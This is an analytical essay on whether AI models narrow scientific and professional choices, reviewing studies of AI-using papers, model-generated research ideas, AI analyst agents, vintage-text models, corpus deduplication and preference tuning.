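It would matter more if AI led scientists to the same problems, or the same ways of testing them, than if it led them to cite the same papers, because two researchers can cite the same ten papers and still ask different questions. The best-known evidence that AI narrows scientists' choice of problems or methods comes from 45 years of published papers, but most of the AI in those papers was used to analyse data rather than to give advice. Research on AI advice is newer, and much of it compares ideas produced by models with ideas that people publish.

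### Machine learning as a research tool

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than develop it. To find these scientists, they trained a language model to recognise AI research from titles and abstracts. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75%. The model scored 0.875 on a sample that experts had labelled, where 1 means flagging every AI paper and nothing else.

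These papers mostly used older machine-learning methods, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images. A geologist who trains a network to find landslides in satellite photographs counts as an AI user, although no model advised her to study landslides. If she got her research question from a chatbot instead, she probably wouldn't count unless the paper's title or abstract mentioned AI. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in papers from 2023 onwards, when language models came into wide use, but they call this analysis preliminary.

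Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. Some of this may be an artefact, because the career analysis counted anyone with a single AI paper as an AI user, and prolific scientists have more chances to write one. If every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, someone with 30 papers would be nine times as likely to count as a user as someone with three. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but those scientists' later output could still differ for reasons other than AI use.

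### How much ground AI papers cover

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used a model that converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers. The numbers work like coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. The researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. They call this distance the knowledge extent. If p₁ to pₙ are the positions of the papers:

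centre: c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n

knowledge extent = the largest of the distances ‖pᵢ − c‖

They repeated this 1,000 times in each field. The median extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the other papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

Extent depends only on the paper farthest from the centre, so one outlier can make clustered papers look widely spread. For example, four papers at positions 0, 0, 0 and 8 on a line have their centre at 2 and an extent of 6. Four papers at 0, 3, 5 and 8 are more evenly spread, but their centre is at 4 and their extent is only 4. Hao and colleagues also measured entropy, which doesn't depend on a single paper, and it too was lower for AI papers, so AI papers probably do cluster more.

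It is less clear that AI has shrunk the range of topics in science, which is what the paper's summary suggests. The paper compares AI papers with other papers in the same field, rather than comparing the field before and after AI. Papers that share a method also share vocabulary, so one would expect them to lie somewhat closer together, and papers that use electron microscopes might do the same. If scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to everything else, the field would cover as many topics as before. It would narrow only if they gave up other topics to write them. The career rewards make that plausible, but this comparison can't show whether it happened.

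Hao and colleagues also looked at pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work, and counted how often one paper in the pair cites the other. The share of pairs linked this way was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. For ten papers, which form 45 pairs, that would mean about seven linked pairs instead of nine. They see this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many scientists gather around a popular result but few build on each other's work.

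A more innocent explanation is that some AI papers introduce tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A plant scientist and a cancer researcher may both cite AlphaFold and have no reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing an AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those citing non-AI papers, which fits this explanation better than theirs.

Their account of why AI papers cluster is more convincing. They found almost no relationship between scientists' uptake of AI in a topic and how popular, influential or well funded that topic already was. The amount of available data mattered much more. Machine learning needs many examples, so scientists who use it may be choosing sensibly when they move toward problems that already have plenty of data and away from questions where data are scarce, such as the origins of natural phenomena.

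Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Even if they are right about the cause, the narrowing they describe could happen without AI advisors or a shared default.

### Asking a model for a research idea

Early studies of AI research ideas mostly assessed whether the ideas were good. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which expert researchers in language processing and a model each wrote ideas, which reviewers judged blind. The survey points out that scores for single ideas can't reveal narrowing. A thousand ideas may each look new compared with the existing literature and still follow a handful of templates.

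Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for such templates. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted the human and AI ideas into seven kinds of motivation and seven kinds of method.

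Depending on the model, 47 to 64% of the AI ideas had the same motivation, that some existing lines of research were disconnected and should be connected, compared with only 12% of the human ideas. The table converts the paper's entropy figures into effective numbers, which have a maximum of seven.

| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of motivations | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
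| Effective number of methods | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

The task may have encouraged this preference. Someone who receives six related papers and a request for an idea will naturally look for a way to combine them. The human authors had no such list, because Chen and colleagues reconstructed it from the finished paper. Still, the preference persisted when the request was reworded, and it became stronger when two of the models reasoned at length before answering. With reasoning, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that proposed to connect separate lines of research rose from 50% to 71%. But the categories are very broad. Proposals to connect two theories of superconductivity or two databases of tumours would fall into the same one, so the study shows a narrow style of argument more than a narrow choice of subjects.

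Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the content of ideas more closely in *IdeaTaste*. They collected the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and had AI agents search it and write over 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

To measure diversity, a judge model compared each proposal with its most similar neighbours on five points: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A proposal scores 100% if its neighbours share none of these points and 0% if they share them all, and sharing a rarer one lowers the score more. These are the average scores for one area, machine learning systems, in batches of 300 proposals.

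| | Agent chooses the topic | Agent gets a topic and can see earlier proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31.9% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.1% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34.9% | 71.6% |
| K2 Horizon | 48.6% | 84.6% |

The human papers scored 85.0%. The agents kept returning to the same ideas when they chose their own topics. With assigned topics, the best agents came very close to the human score, though none reached it in any area. Most of the improvement came from the topics, since K2 Horizon scored 82.8% with an assigned topic and without seeing earlier proposals. Zhong and colleagues drew the topics from the existing literature in proportion to how often they occurred, with extra weight on recent years, so the added variety originally came from people.

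This suggests that a model's effect on diversity depends heavily on how scientists use it. Students who ask it what to study may all get much the same answer, while helping a student with a problem she has already chosen may hardly reduce the variety of her field. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for product ideas. When people chose the problem and an agent supplied the solution, the ideas were among the most varied of any strategy, although people working without AI produced even more varied ideas. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder ended up with ideas that were much more alike.

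### Whether the unusual ideas are any good

A model that proposes unfamiliar ideas could widen a field even if its ideas resemble each other. The proposals in IdeaTaste differed from what people later published, matching the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. The agents often picked a problem that human researchers were also working on, but rarely the same approach.

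Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them proposals and half papers from 2026, without telling them which were which. The reviewers gave the papers an average of 71 out of 100 for expected success and the proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored lowest, at 47. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

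I would be a mistake to lean on that conclusion too heavily.

The reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers were AI-generated, so the blinding only partly worked. They may have given lower scores to work they thought was AI-generated. The papers also had an advantage, because their ideas had already worked well enough for somebody to write them up. None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals scored slightly higher than the papers for soundness and clearly higher for presentation and contribution.

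### One dataset, many analysts

Scientists also choose how to analyse their data, and reasonable people choose differently. In a 2024 study by Menkveld and colleagues, 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same trading data and got noticeably different results. This extra uncertainty, which comes from analysts' choices rather than the data, is called nonstandard error.

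Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated the exercise with 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. Each agent worked alone on ten years of trades in a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents, too, disagreed about whether trading volume had risen or fallen. Ninety measured it in dollars and found a rise of about 6% a year, while 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 5%. Both answers can be right, because the dollar value of trades can rise while fewer shares are traded if share prices go up.

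Much of the disagreement was between models. All the Opus agents measured market efficiency with one standard statistic, while 87% of the Sonnet agents used another. A laboratory that used only Opus would not have seen that the choice of statistic mattered.

All 150 agents used the same form of analysis, a straight trend line fitted over time. In the human study, 58% of teams instead calculated relative changes from one period to the next. In their follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao note that their instructions to the agents asked for an average change per year, which may have steered them towards a trend line.

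Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) make a closer comparison in *AI “Errors”* by giving GPT-5.2 the task originally given to humans. The model wrote code from a description of the data, and the researchers ran the code. These were the choices for the hypothesis about market efficiency.

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a trend line | 36% | 100% |
| Calculate relative changes | 58% | 0% |
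| Calculate differences in logarithms | 6% | 0% |
| Leave extreme values untreated | 66% | 100% |
| Analyse daily figures | 32% | 1% |

The first three rows are alternatives to one another. The effective number of alternatives used was 2.3 across the human teams and 1 for the model. This is one of the clearest cases of narrowing measured against a proper human baseline.

The model's departures from human practice were partly an improvement, and Huang and colleagues call some of them "benevolent". Calculating relative changes from daily figures and scaling them up to a year can produce a huge bias, and the model avoided combining the two steps. But leaving every extreme value untreated is harder to defend as a rule for all analysts, because the right treatment depends on whether those values are errors.

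Narrower methods also didn't always produce narrower results. As originally reported, the middle half of the AI estimates spanned a narrower range for three hypotheses, about the same range for one and a wider range for two. When Huang and colleagues recalculated every estimate within a common framework, the AI results were more tightly grouped for all six hypotheses.

### Copying the best report

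Gao and Xiao then had two AI reviewers criticise each agent's report. In response, 42% of the agents changed how they measured something, but the overall spread of results stayed almost the same. In the human study, feedback had reduced the spread by 47% over four stages.

Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and could revise its own. This time, among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. Gao and Xiao attribute the convergence to imitation. Better arguments don't seem to explain it, because agents switched in both directions. On trading volume, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

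In IdeaTaste, by contrast, agents that could see each other's proposals produced about as much variety as those that couldn't. The tasks probably explain the difference. The IdeaTaste agents were writing new proposals and used earlier ones to see what to avoid, whereas the financial analysts were revising their work after seeing which reports had received the highest marks. The analysts' situation is the more worrying one if research agents learn from published papers and treat prestige as a guide to method. It is also worse than sharing results, as in Zollman's model, because copying a method adds no evidence about whether it works.

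Agents can produce more variety when asked. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents assigned different personas reached different conclusions from the same data, although human and AI reviewers saw no major errors in the analyses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a related experiment, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, in which changing the model and persona produced about as much spread as human studies do. Researchers can use this variety to test how fragile a result is, but they can also use it to pick the persona that gives the most convenient answer.

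### Whether variety produces better results

Trying an unusual approach takes time away from proven ones. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) tested whether variety improves results in machine learning competitions. They analysed 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 past contests from the website Kaggle. An attempt earned a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human competitors. Each agent began by drafting up to five ideas. The researchers recorded which type of model each draft proposed to train and calculated the entropy of these choices, a measure of how varied they were.

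Agents with more varied first drafts tended to win more medals. Better language models might both have more ideas and write better code, so the researchers ran an experiment on 22 of the contests. All the agents ran on DeepSeek R1, but some were told to come up with similar ideas. With that instruction, the share of contests in which the first five drafts used no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one version of the agent and 8.4 in another.

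This is better evidence than the correlation, but the instructions changed more than variety. The normal agents were also told to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, and the restricted agents weren't. The missing advice may explain some of the lost medals. *FML-bench* (2025) also found that agents that explored more widely tended to do better on several research tasks, though this too is only a correlation.

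The software around the model had a large effect on variety. When an agent called AIDE ran on o3, 70% of its first drafts used one of two familiar approaches, decision trees or convolutional networks. With another agent running on o3, a similar share was spread across four approaches. A research group could therefore get more varied suggestions without changing its model.

All of this concerns variety within one agent's search. An agent can try five approaches to each problem and still give every laboratory in the field the same five.

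### When the model chooses better than the experts

The strongest case for taking a model's advice comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data or modelling human preferences. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and did the same for human experts, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

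The score is a ratio of computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

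A researcher with this kind of problem would have good reason to let Opus 5.5 choose her next experiment. The experts were also not noticeably more inventive. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the final solutions by novelty. Neither the 540 AI solutions nor the human solutions contained any component that was missing from the literature. About 72% of the human solutions combined known components, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a component.

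The test leaves out the choice of problem, where the agents in IdeaTaste showed the least variety. It also suits models because each problem came with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts always had the score, so they might also have done worse without it. In the best human attempts, the experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, which the model Fable 5.1 rarely did.

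### When every laboratory gets the same good idea

Good advice for one laboratory can be bad for a field if every laboratory gets it. Suppose ten laboratories are working on the same problem and each can try one approach. An approach picked by an expert has a 20% chance of working, and one picked by a model has a 30% chance. If ten experts pick ten different approaches, whose chances are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the model gives all ten laboratories the same approach, that chance falls to 30%, even though each laboratory is more likely to succeed than it would be with an expert's pick.

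The model can do better than the experts even if its suggestions are less varied. If it spreads the laboratories over seven approaches, each with a 30% chance of working, at least one works 92% of the time. With six approaches the figure is 88%, just below that for the experts. Real experts would also choose some of the same approaches as each other, which lowers the number the model needs. Whether the model does better therefore depends on how often it repeats itself when different laboratories ask. Comparing the six attempts that each model made at every TasteVal problem would be a good first step towards finding out.

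Like the firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model, laboratories have little reason to correct the problem themselves. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that shows the same conflict in creative writing. People with access to AI wrote stories that readers rated as more creative, but the stories were more alike.

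Unlike a story writer, a scientist usually brings a speciality, equipment and unpublished results. If she tells the model about them, its advice should vary more between laboratories, much as assigned topics made the proposals in IdeaTaste more varied. This protection against narrowing is weakest for newcomers who have no project yet and for automated systems that choose their own questions.

The pull towards data-rich problems could also return as a pull towards problems that can be scored quickly. If models are most efficient where an experiment gives a clear score within minutes, laboratories that rely on them will get more results from such problems and may take on more of them. A field biologist who must wait three summers for an answer would gain much less from the same advisor, even if it chose experiments well.

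## Changing what models are trained on

If a model keeps recommending a method that takes up thousands of pages of its corpus, one remedy is to change the corpus. Developers could add text from other periods, give some sources more weight, or train a model for a single subject. They could also leave the corpus alone and have the model look up documents. In Parikh's census, word frequency poorly predicted which answers models gave most often, so changing the mix of text may change the advice less than expected.

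### A million old books

Old books are a large source of text written before today's professional fashions. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, which Google began scanning in 2006. They contain about 242 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly nine in ten of the scanned volumes with a usable date come from between 1820 and 1920. English makes up 44% of the text, followed by German and French.

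Adding the collection to a corpus would increase the variety of languages and periods more than the variety of professional methods. Literature accounts for 24% of the volumes and law for 13%, but medicine for only 3% and technology for under 2%. Much of the practical advice is also obsolete. Most of the medical books must predate antibiotics, and a farming manual from 1910 would almost certainly not recommend hybrid corn. The books also reflect the fashions of their own time and the preferences of the people who kept them. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) reports a warning that models trained on old text depend on which archives survived and were digitised.

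### What a model from 1930 takes for granted

Several groups have trained models only on old text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. For comparison, they also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

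When a historian asked talkie 100 times what year it was, the median answer was about 1860, according to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* In one answer, the current American president was Buchanan, and Lincoln was expected to succeed him. A model with a cutoff at the end of 1930 can therefore give answers that belong to the middle of the previous century. Its advice seems to reflect the accumulated text rather than the time of the cutoff. But Levine and colleagues taught talkie to converse using books such as an etiquette manual from 1859, and Res Obscura thinks this made its manner more Victorian. Asking the version without that extra training what year it is would help separate the two causes.

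The period of a model's training texts affects more than the dates in its answers. When asked about the distant future, talkie wrote about Heaven and the end of earthly things. When the historian asked 70 copies about themselves, they mostly described men, often in London, with occupations such as physician or gentleman. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875, and the model described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Current models presumably also reflect the assumptions of their period, which are harder to notice because their users share them. A manager could learn something by comparing answers from older and current models, but would be unwise to rely on the older model's advice to run a company.

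Telling a modern model to answer like an engineer from 1930 doesn't work well, though it would be much cheaper than training a model only on old text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its writing fit the period. Further training on such prose produced text that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. However, models trained only on old text are still weak writers. In tests by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, they did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer for the period, but commercial models were far ahead when each model had to write its own answer.

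Part of the weakness comes from how old texts are transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that, for a given amount of computation, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that got almost 98% of its training text from Harvard's collection. The model answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77%.

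Keeping modern ideas out is also difficult. Luo and colleagues tried to exclude everything after 1913, but their model knew of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to the library's records, which can date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers during its later training, and a smaller version of talkie came out of that stage writing in listicles, a modern habit, even though its original corpus contained no modern web pages.

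Old text may be more useful for studying professional fashions than for counteracting them. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a family of models that researchers built for forecasting, with a training cutoff in each year from 1999 to 2024. Someone could have each model complete the same sentence about the best way to reduce factory defects, then compare the answers with the years when companies adopted and dropped Six Sigma. This would show how long a method still appears in models' answers after people have stopped using it.

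### Nine hundred copies of one article

Developers can also keep the same sources but weight them differently. They often begin by removing near-duplicates. Suppose a corpus contains 900 near-identical articles recommending method A and 100 distinct articles recommending method B. The table shows three ways of counting them.

| Rule | Weight of A | Weight of B | A's share | Effective number of methods (1/HHI) |
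|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every article | 900 | 100 | 90% | 1.2 |
| Keep one copy of each | 1 | 100 | 1% | 1.0 |
| Count copies by their square root | 30 | 100 | 23% | 1.6 |

Keeping one copy makes the corpus less balanced, because it replaces a heavy majority for A with an even heavier one for B. The square root rule balances the corpus best, but only because of the numbers in this example.

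How many copies to keep depends on why the articles are alike. If 900 websites reprinted one press release, they contain one piece of evidence and a single copy is enough. But if 900 companies filled in the same form to report that method A had worked for them, deleting all but one would throw away 899 results. Software that compares only the wording can't tell these cases apart.

Cargnelutti and colleagues looked for duplicates by giving each book a short code computed from its overlapping seven-character strings. Nearly identical texts usually get the same code. They discarded matches between books in different languages or of clearly different lengths, which left 41,366 surplus copies, just under 4% of the collection. They listed these copies instead of deleting them, because users need different rules for removing duplicates.

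The method finds copied text but not copied ideas, which is an important limitation when it comes to fashion. Consultants who promoted quality circles made much the same case in their own words, so the method would have kept all their articles. Cargnelutti and colleagues cite research showing that removing duplicates improves models' general performance, but they did not train models with and without the duplicates, so their work can't show whether removing them would change recommendations.

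### Rare sources, dates and failures

Developers can also reweight the data by repeating rare material. To raise technology from 1.7% of Harvard's volumes to 10%, a developer would have to include each technical book about six and a half times. The model might then memorise particular books instead of learning about the subject. Rarity is also a poor sign of merit, because few people write about either good methods that have been neglected or bad ones that everyone has abandoned.

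Labelling text by date seems more promising. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions a 2022 model that made dates explicit, so that users could ask for a fact as it stood at a particular time. With such labels, a model might learn that most of the praise for quality circles came before 1984 and most of the doubts came later, rather than averaging the two. This depends on reliable dates, however, and only 68% of the entries for Harvard's collection had a usable one. The journals that misled Luo and colleagues also show that an apparently precise date can be wrong by decades.

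Neither change adds information about what worked. For that, a corpus would need records of outcomes, including failed projects and abandoned methods. Suppose 1,000 companies try a method, and it succeeds in 300 and fails in 700. Journalists write about 30% of the successes and 2% of the failures, producing 90 favourable articles and 14 unfavourable ones. A model trained on these articles learns from a set that is 87% favourable, although the method failed in 70% of the companies. If every company also files a one-page record of its result, the favourable share of the documents falls to 35%.

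Such records would be hard to collect, since companies have little reason to publish their failures. A recorded failure may also reflect how badly the company carried out the method, as with many American quality circles. The remedies can also conflict, because software that removes near-duplicates might delete most of seven hundred short failure reports written on the same form.

Neither the vintage-model projects nor the work on Harvard's books tested how any of these changes (removing duplicates, repeating rare sources, adding dates, adding outcomes) affects professional advice. Researchers could test one of the changes with fairly little compute by training two small models on the same text, making the change for only one of them, and asking both for recommendations in a field where the better method is known.

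### A model for one subject

Training a separate model for each field could preserve variety that general models lose. The best evidence for this is *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), which asked 29 models for the best or most promising way to deal with climate change. The researchers collected 50 answers from every model to each of 64 wordings of the question. They then had another model extract the solutions and sorted these into 48 topics.

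Peter and colleagues' main comparison covered eight families of open models. In each family, they compared the base model, which has had only the first stage of training, with versions the developer had trained further to follow instructions. The base models gave the most varied answers. The instruction-trained versions mentioned renewable energy far more and changes to politics or the economic system far less. Answers narrowed most in the large instruction-trained models.

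According to the paper's summary, renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear. This overstates the change, because the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. If a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by 45 gives about 11 to 1, or 92% of answers, which is still a large increase but only between four and five times as often.

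The specialised model was ClimateGPT, which its developers had trained further to answer climate questions. It kept more of the base models' range than any other finished model, although it too suppressed alternative economic systems. Asking four widely used commercial models to brainstorm before answering also helped, but less. Peter and colleagues conclude that keeping a range of views may require many smaller specialised models instead of a few general ones.

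One specialised model is weak evidence for that conclusion. ClimateGPT dates from 2024 and differs from the others in more than its subject, so the variety in its answers could come from an older design or lighter training in how to answer. When the researchers repeated the study with questions about poverty and homelessness, they found similar narrowing in general models but did not test a specialised one. The questions also asked for the best solution, often in a single sentence, and a model that has learned to answer such questions directly will mention fewer things. Peter and colleagues accept that variety is not a goal in itself.

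Specialised training could make professional advice less diverse. In 1983, a corpus made up mainly of management journals would have contained proportionally more enthusiasm for quality circles than a general one. Engineers, economists and campaigners write about climate from different positions, but a profession's own literature may be much more uniform. Somebody also has to pay to keep a specialised model up to date, and small professions are the least able to do so.

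### Looking it up instead

Document lookup can widen the range of claims a model makes without retraining it. When Wright and colleagues compared models' claims, the effective number of claims per topic averaged about 940 without lookup and 1,600 with it. Search results averaged about 3,100. Smaller models also made more varied claims, with roughly 1,130 effective claims for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. That gives a little support to the case for small specialised models, though none of the models tested was specialised.

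Across 12 countries and a set of general topics, the benefit of lookup was greatest where the search results were most varied (a correlation of 0.73). Topics connected with the United States gained more than most, probably because the researchers searched from there. For five of eight other countries, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia better than the local one, and they didn't match the local one significantly better for any of the eight. A profession with one dominant trade magazine might gain as little from lookup as a country with few pages in the search results.

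The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary lookup varies a model's answers. Wright and colleagues shuffled the order of the relevant passages to see how changing the material affected the answers, whereas a commercial product may give thousands of users the same top three pages. They also measured facts and opinions about subjects such as the Berlin Wall, not recommendations. A model can learn through lookup that a new database exists and still not recommend it. When Alemohammad and colleagues gave eleven models the same lists of papers, the models still favoured the same ones.

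### When models learn from their own advice

All of these remedies become harder if models increasingly learn from, or look up, text written by other models. Suppose methods A and B account for 60% and 40% of the writing on a subject. A model exaggerates A's lead by squaring the odds, from 1.5 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, so it recommends A 69% of the time. Half of the next corpus is text by that model, and the other half is human writing, still split 60 to 40.

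| Model generation | A's share of the corpus | A's share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 69% |
| Second | 65% | 77% |
| Third | 68% | 82% |
| Fourth | 71% | 86% |
| Long run | 75% | 90% |

A's lead has grown even though nobody has learned anything new about it. Its share levels off at 90% because people still write half of the text independently of the model. If models write only a fifth of each corpus, it levels off at 74%. But if people also come to use and write about whatever the model recommends, A's share keeps growing and B eventually disappears. The outcome therefore depends less on how much text models write than on whether people keep writing from their own experience.

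Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025) models that human choice. People can learn from the full range of knowledge at full cost, or from a cheaper AI that leaves out the extremes. What they learn adds to the public stock of knowledge. Under the model's default settings, when the AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when it has no price advantage. Peterson calls the gradual narrowing of public knowledge "knowledge collapse". It happens only if AI output omits unusual ideas and people underrate what they are missing. If they notice that rare knowledge is valuable, they can pay for it, and the collapse slows or stops.

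The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. Peter and colleagues found that finished models leave out ideas that base models mention, but Wright and colleagues found that diversity rose rather than collapsed in most model families. That rise doesn't settle what happens to the people who use the models. A population that switched from reading search results to asking even GPT-5, the most diverse model, would still lose some of the variety available to it.

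Peterson's argument is about narrowing, while *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) is more about entrenchment. It proposes that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, then learn the strengthened beliefs from new text. A false belief could then become very hard to dislodge. This would happen only if users trust the model enough to change their views, later models are trained on what those users write, and both users and models give too little weight to new evidence from outside the loop.

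Qiu and colleagues found the pattern in simulations with language models. They also studied records of conversations with GPT models, where diversity dropped suddenly after new versions appeared and stayed lower. The timing suggests that the new versions caused the drop, but they could also have attracted different users or tasks, and narrower conversations don't prove that anybody's beliefs changed. The software audits don't fit the hypothesis well. Drizzle overtook Prisma in Claude Code's choices, while a loop that only strengthened existing habits would have kept Prisma ahead, though such a loop could still entrench Drizzle from now on.

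Developers could protect a corpus from feedback by using only text from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared and model-written text began to spread. That would keep out nearly all of the models' own advice, but it would also exclude every tool, result and failure that people have written about since, fixing the profession's methods as they stood in 2022. Wright and colleagues recommend a milder measure for the collections that models search, which is to keep them varied and limit how much model-written text enters them. This depends on being able to recognise such text, and it could also exclude genuine accounts, such as a company's report of its own failed project that a chatbot wrote up.

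## Changing how models are tuned and asked

A model can learn about several methods from a varied corpus and still recommend the same one nearly every time, because tuning can turn a modest preference for one method into a default. Developers can change how they tune a model, and although users can't, they can change what they ask it.

### How tuning turns a lead into a default

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference tuning narrows a model's answers partly because raters like familiar text. They treat a rater's score for an answer as the sum of its merit and a bonus for being typical. Their measure of typicality is the logarithm of the probability that the pretrained model gives the answer:

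score = merit + α × ln(original probability)

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for the familiar. Tuning looks for the model with the highest average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. If β sets the size of that penalty, the best solution is proportional to

(original probability)^γ × e^(merit/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the merit term cancels out, so tuning raises each answer's probability to the power γ and rescales the results to add up to one. The power is above one whenever raters prefer familiar answers at all. This is what happens to three equally good methods if γ is 3.

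| Method | Before tuning | Cubed | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.216 | 88.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.027 | 11.1% |
| C | 10% | 0.001 | 0.4% |

The effective number of methods (1/HHI) falls from 2.2 to 1.3, and C goes from one answer in ten to about one in 244.

The same formula shows how tuning could entrench a method. Suppose method B is better than method A but starts out half as likely as A. Without the bonus for familiarity, B overtakes A once its advantage in merit more than doubles its odds against A. If γ is 3, that advantage has to multiply the odds by more than eight, so it must be three times as large.

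To check that raters prefer typical answers, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the pretrained model used to measure typicality. But the more typical answer may also have been clearer, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. The estimates also use the average probability per token, whereas the formula applies to whole answers, so they don't give the value of γ for a real model.

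Raters' taste probably explains only part of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from one family of models after each stage of training. Variety fell from 45% to 21% after the model learned from example answers, then to 11% after preference tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can also leave a model's answers too varied, depending on the model and the dataset.

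### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that users can apply themselves. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. A tuned model tends to give the most typical response to any request, so when asked for one joke, it tends to repeat the same one. When the user asks for several jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a range of jokes, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

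The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one answer at a time. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and their scores rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 1.90 to 2.39 for poems. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models.

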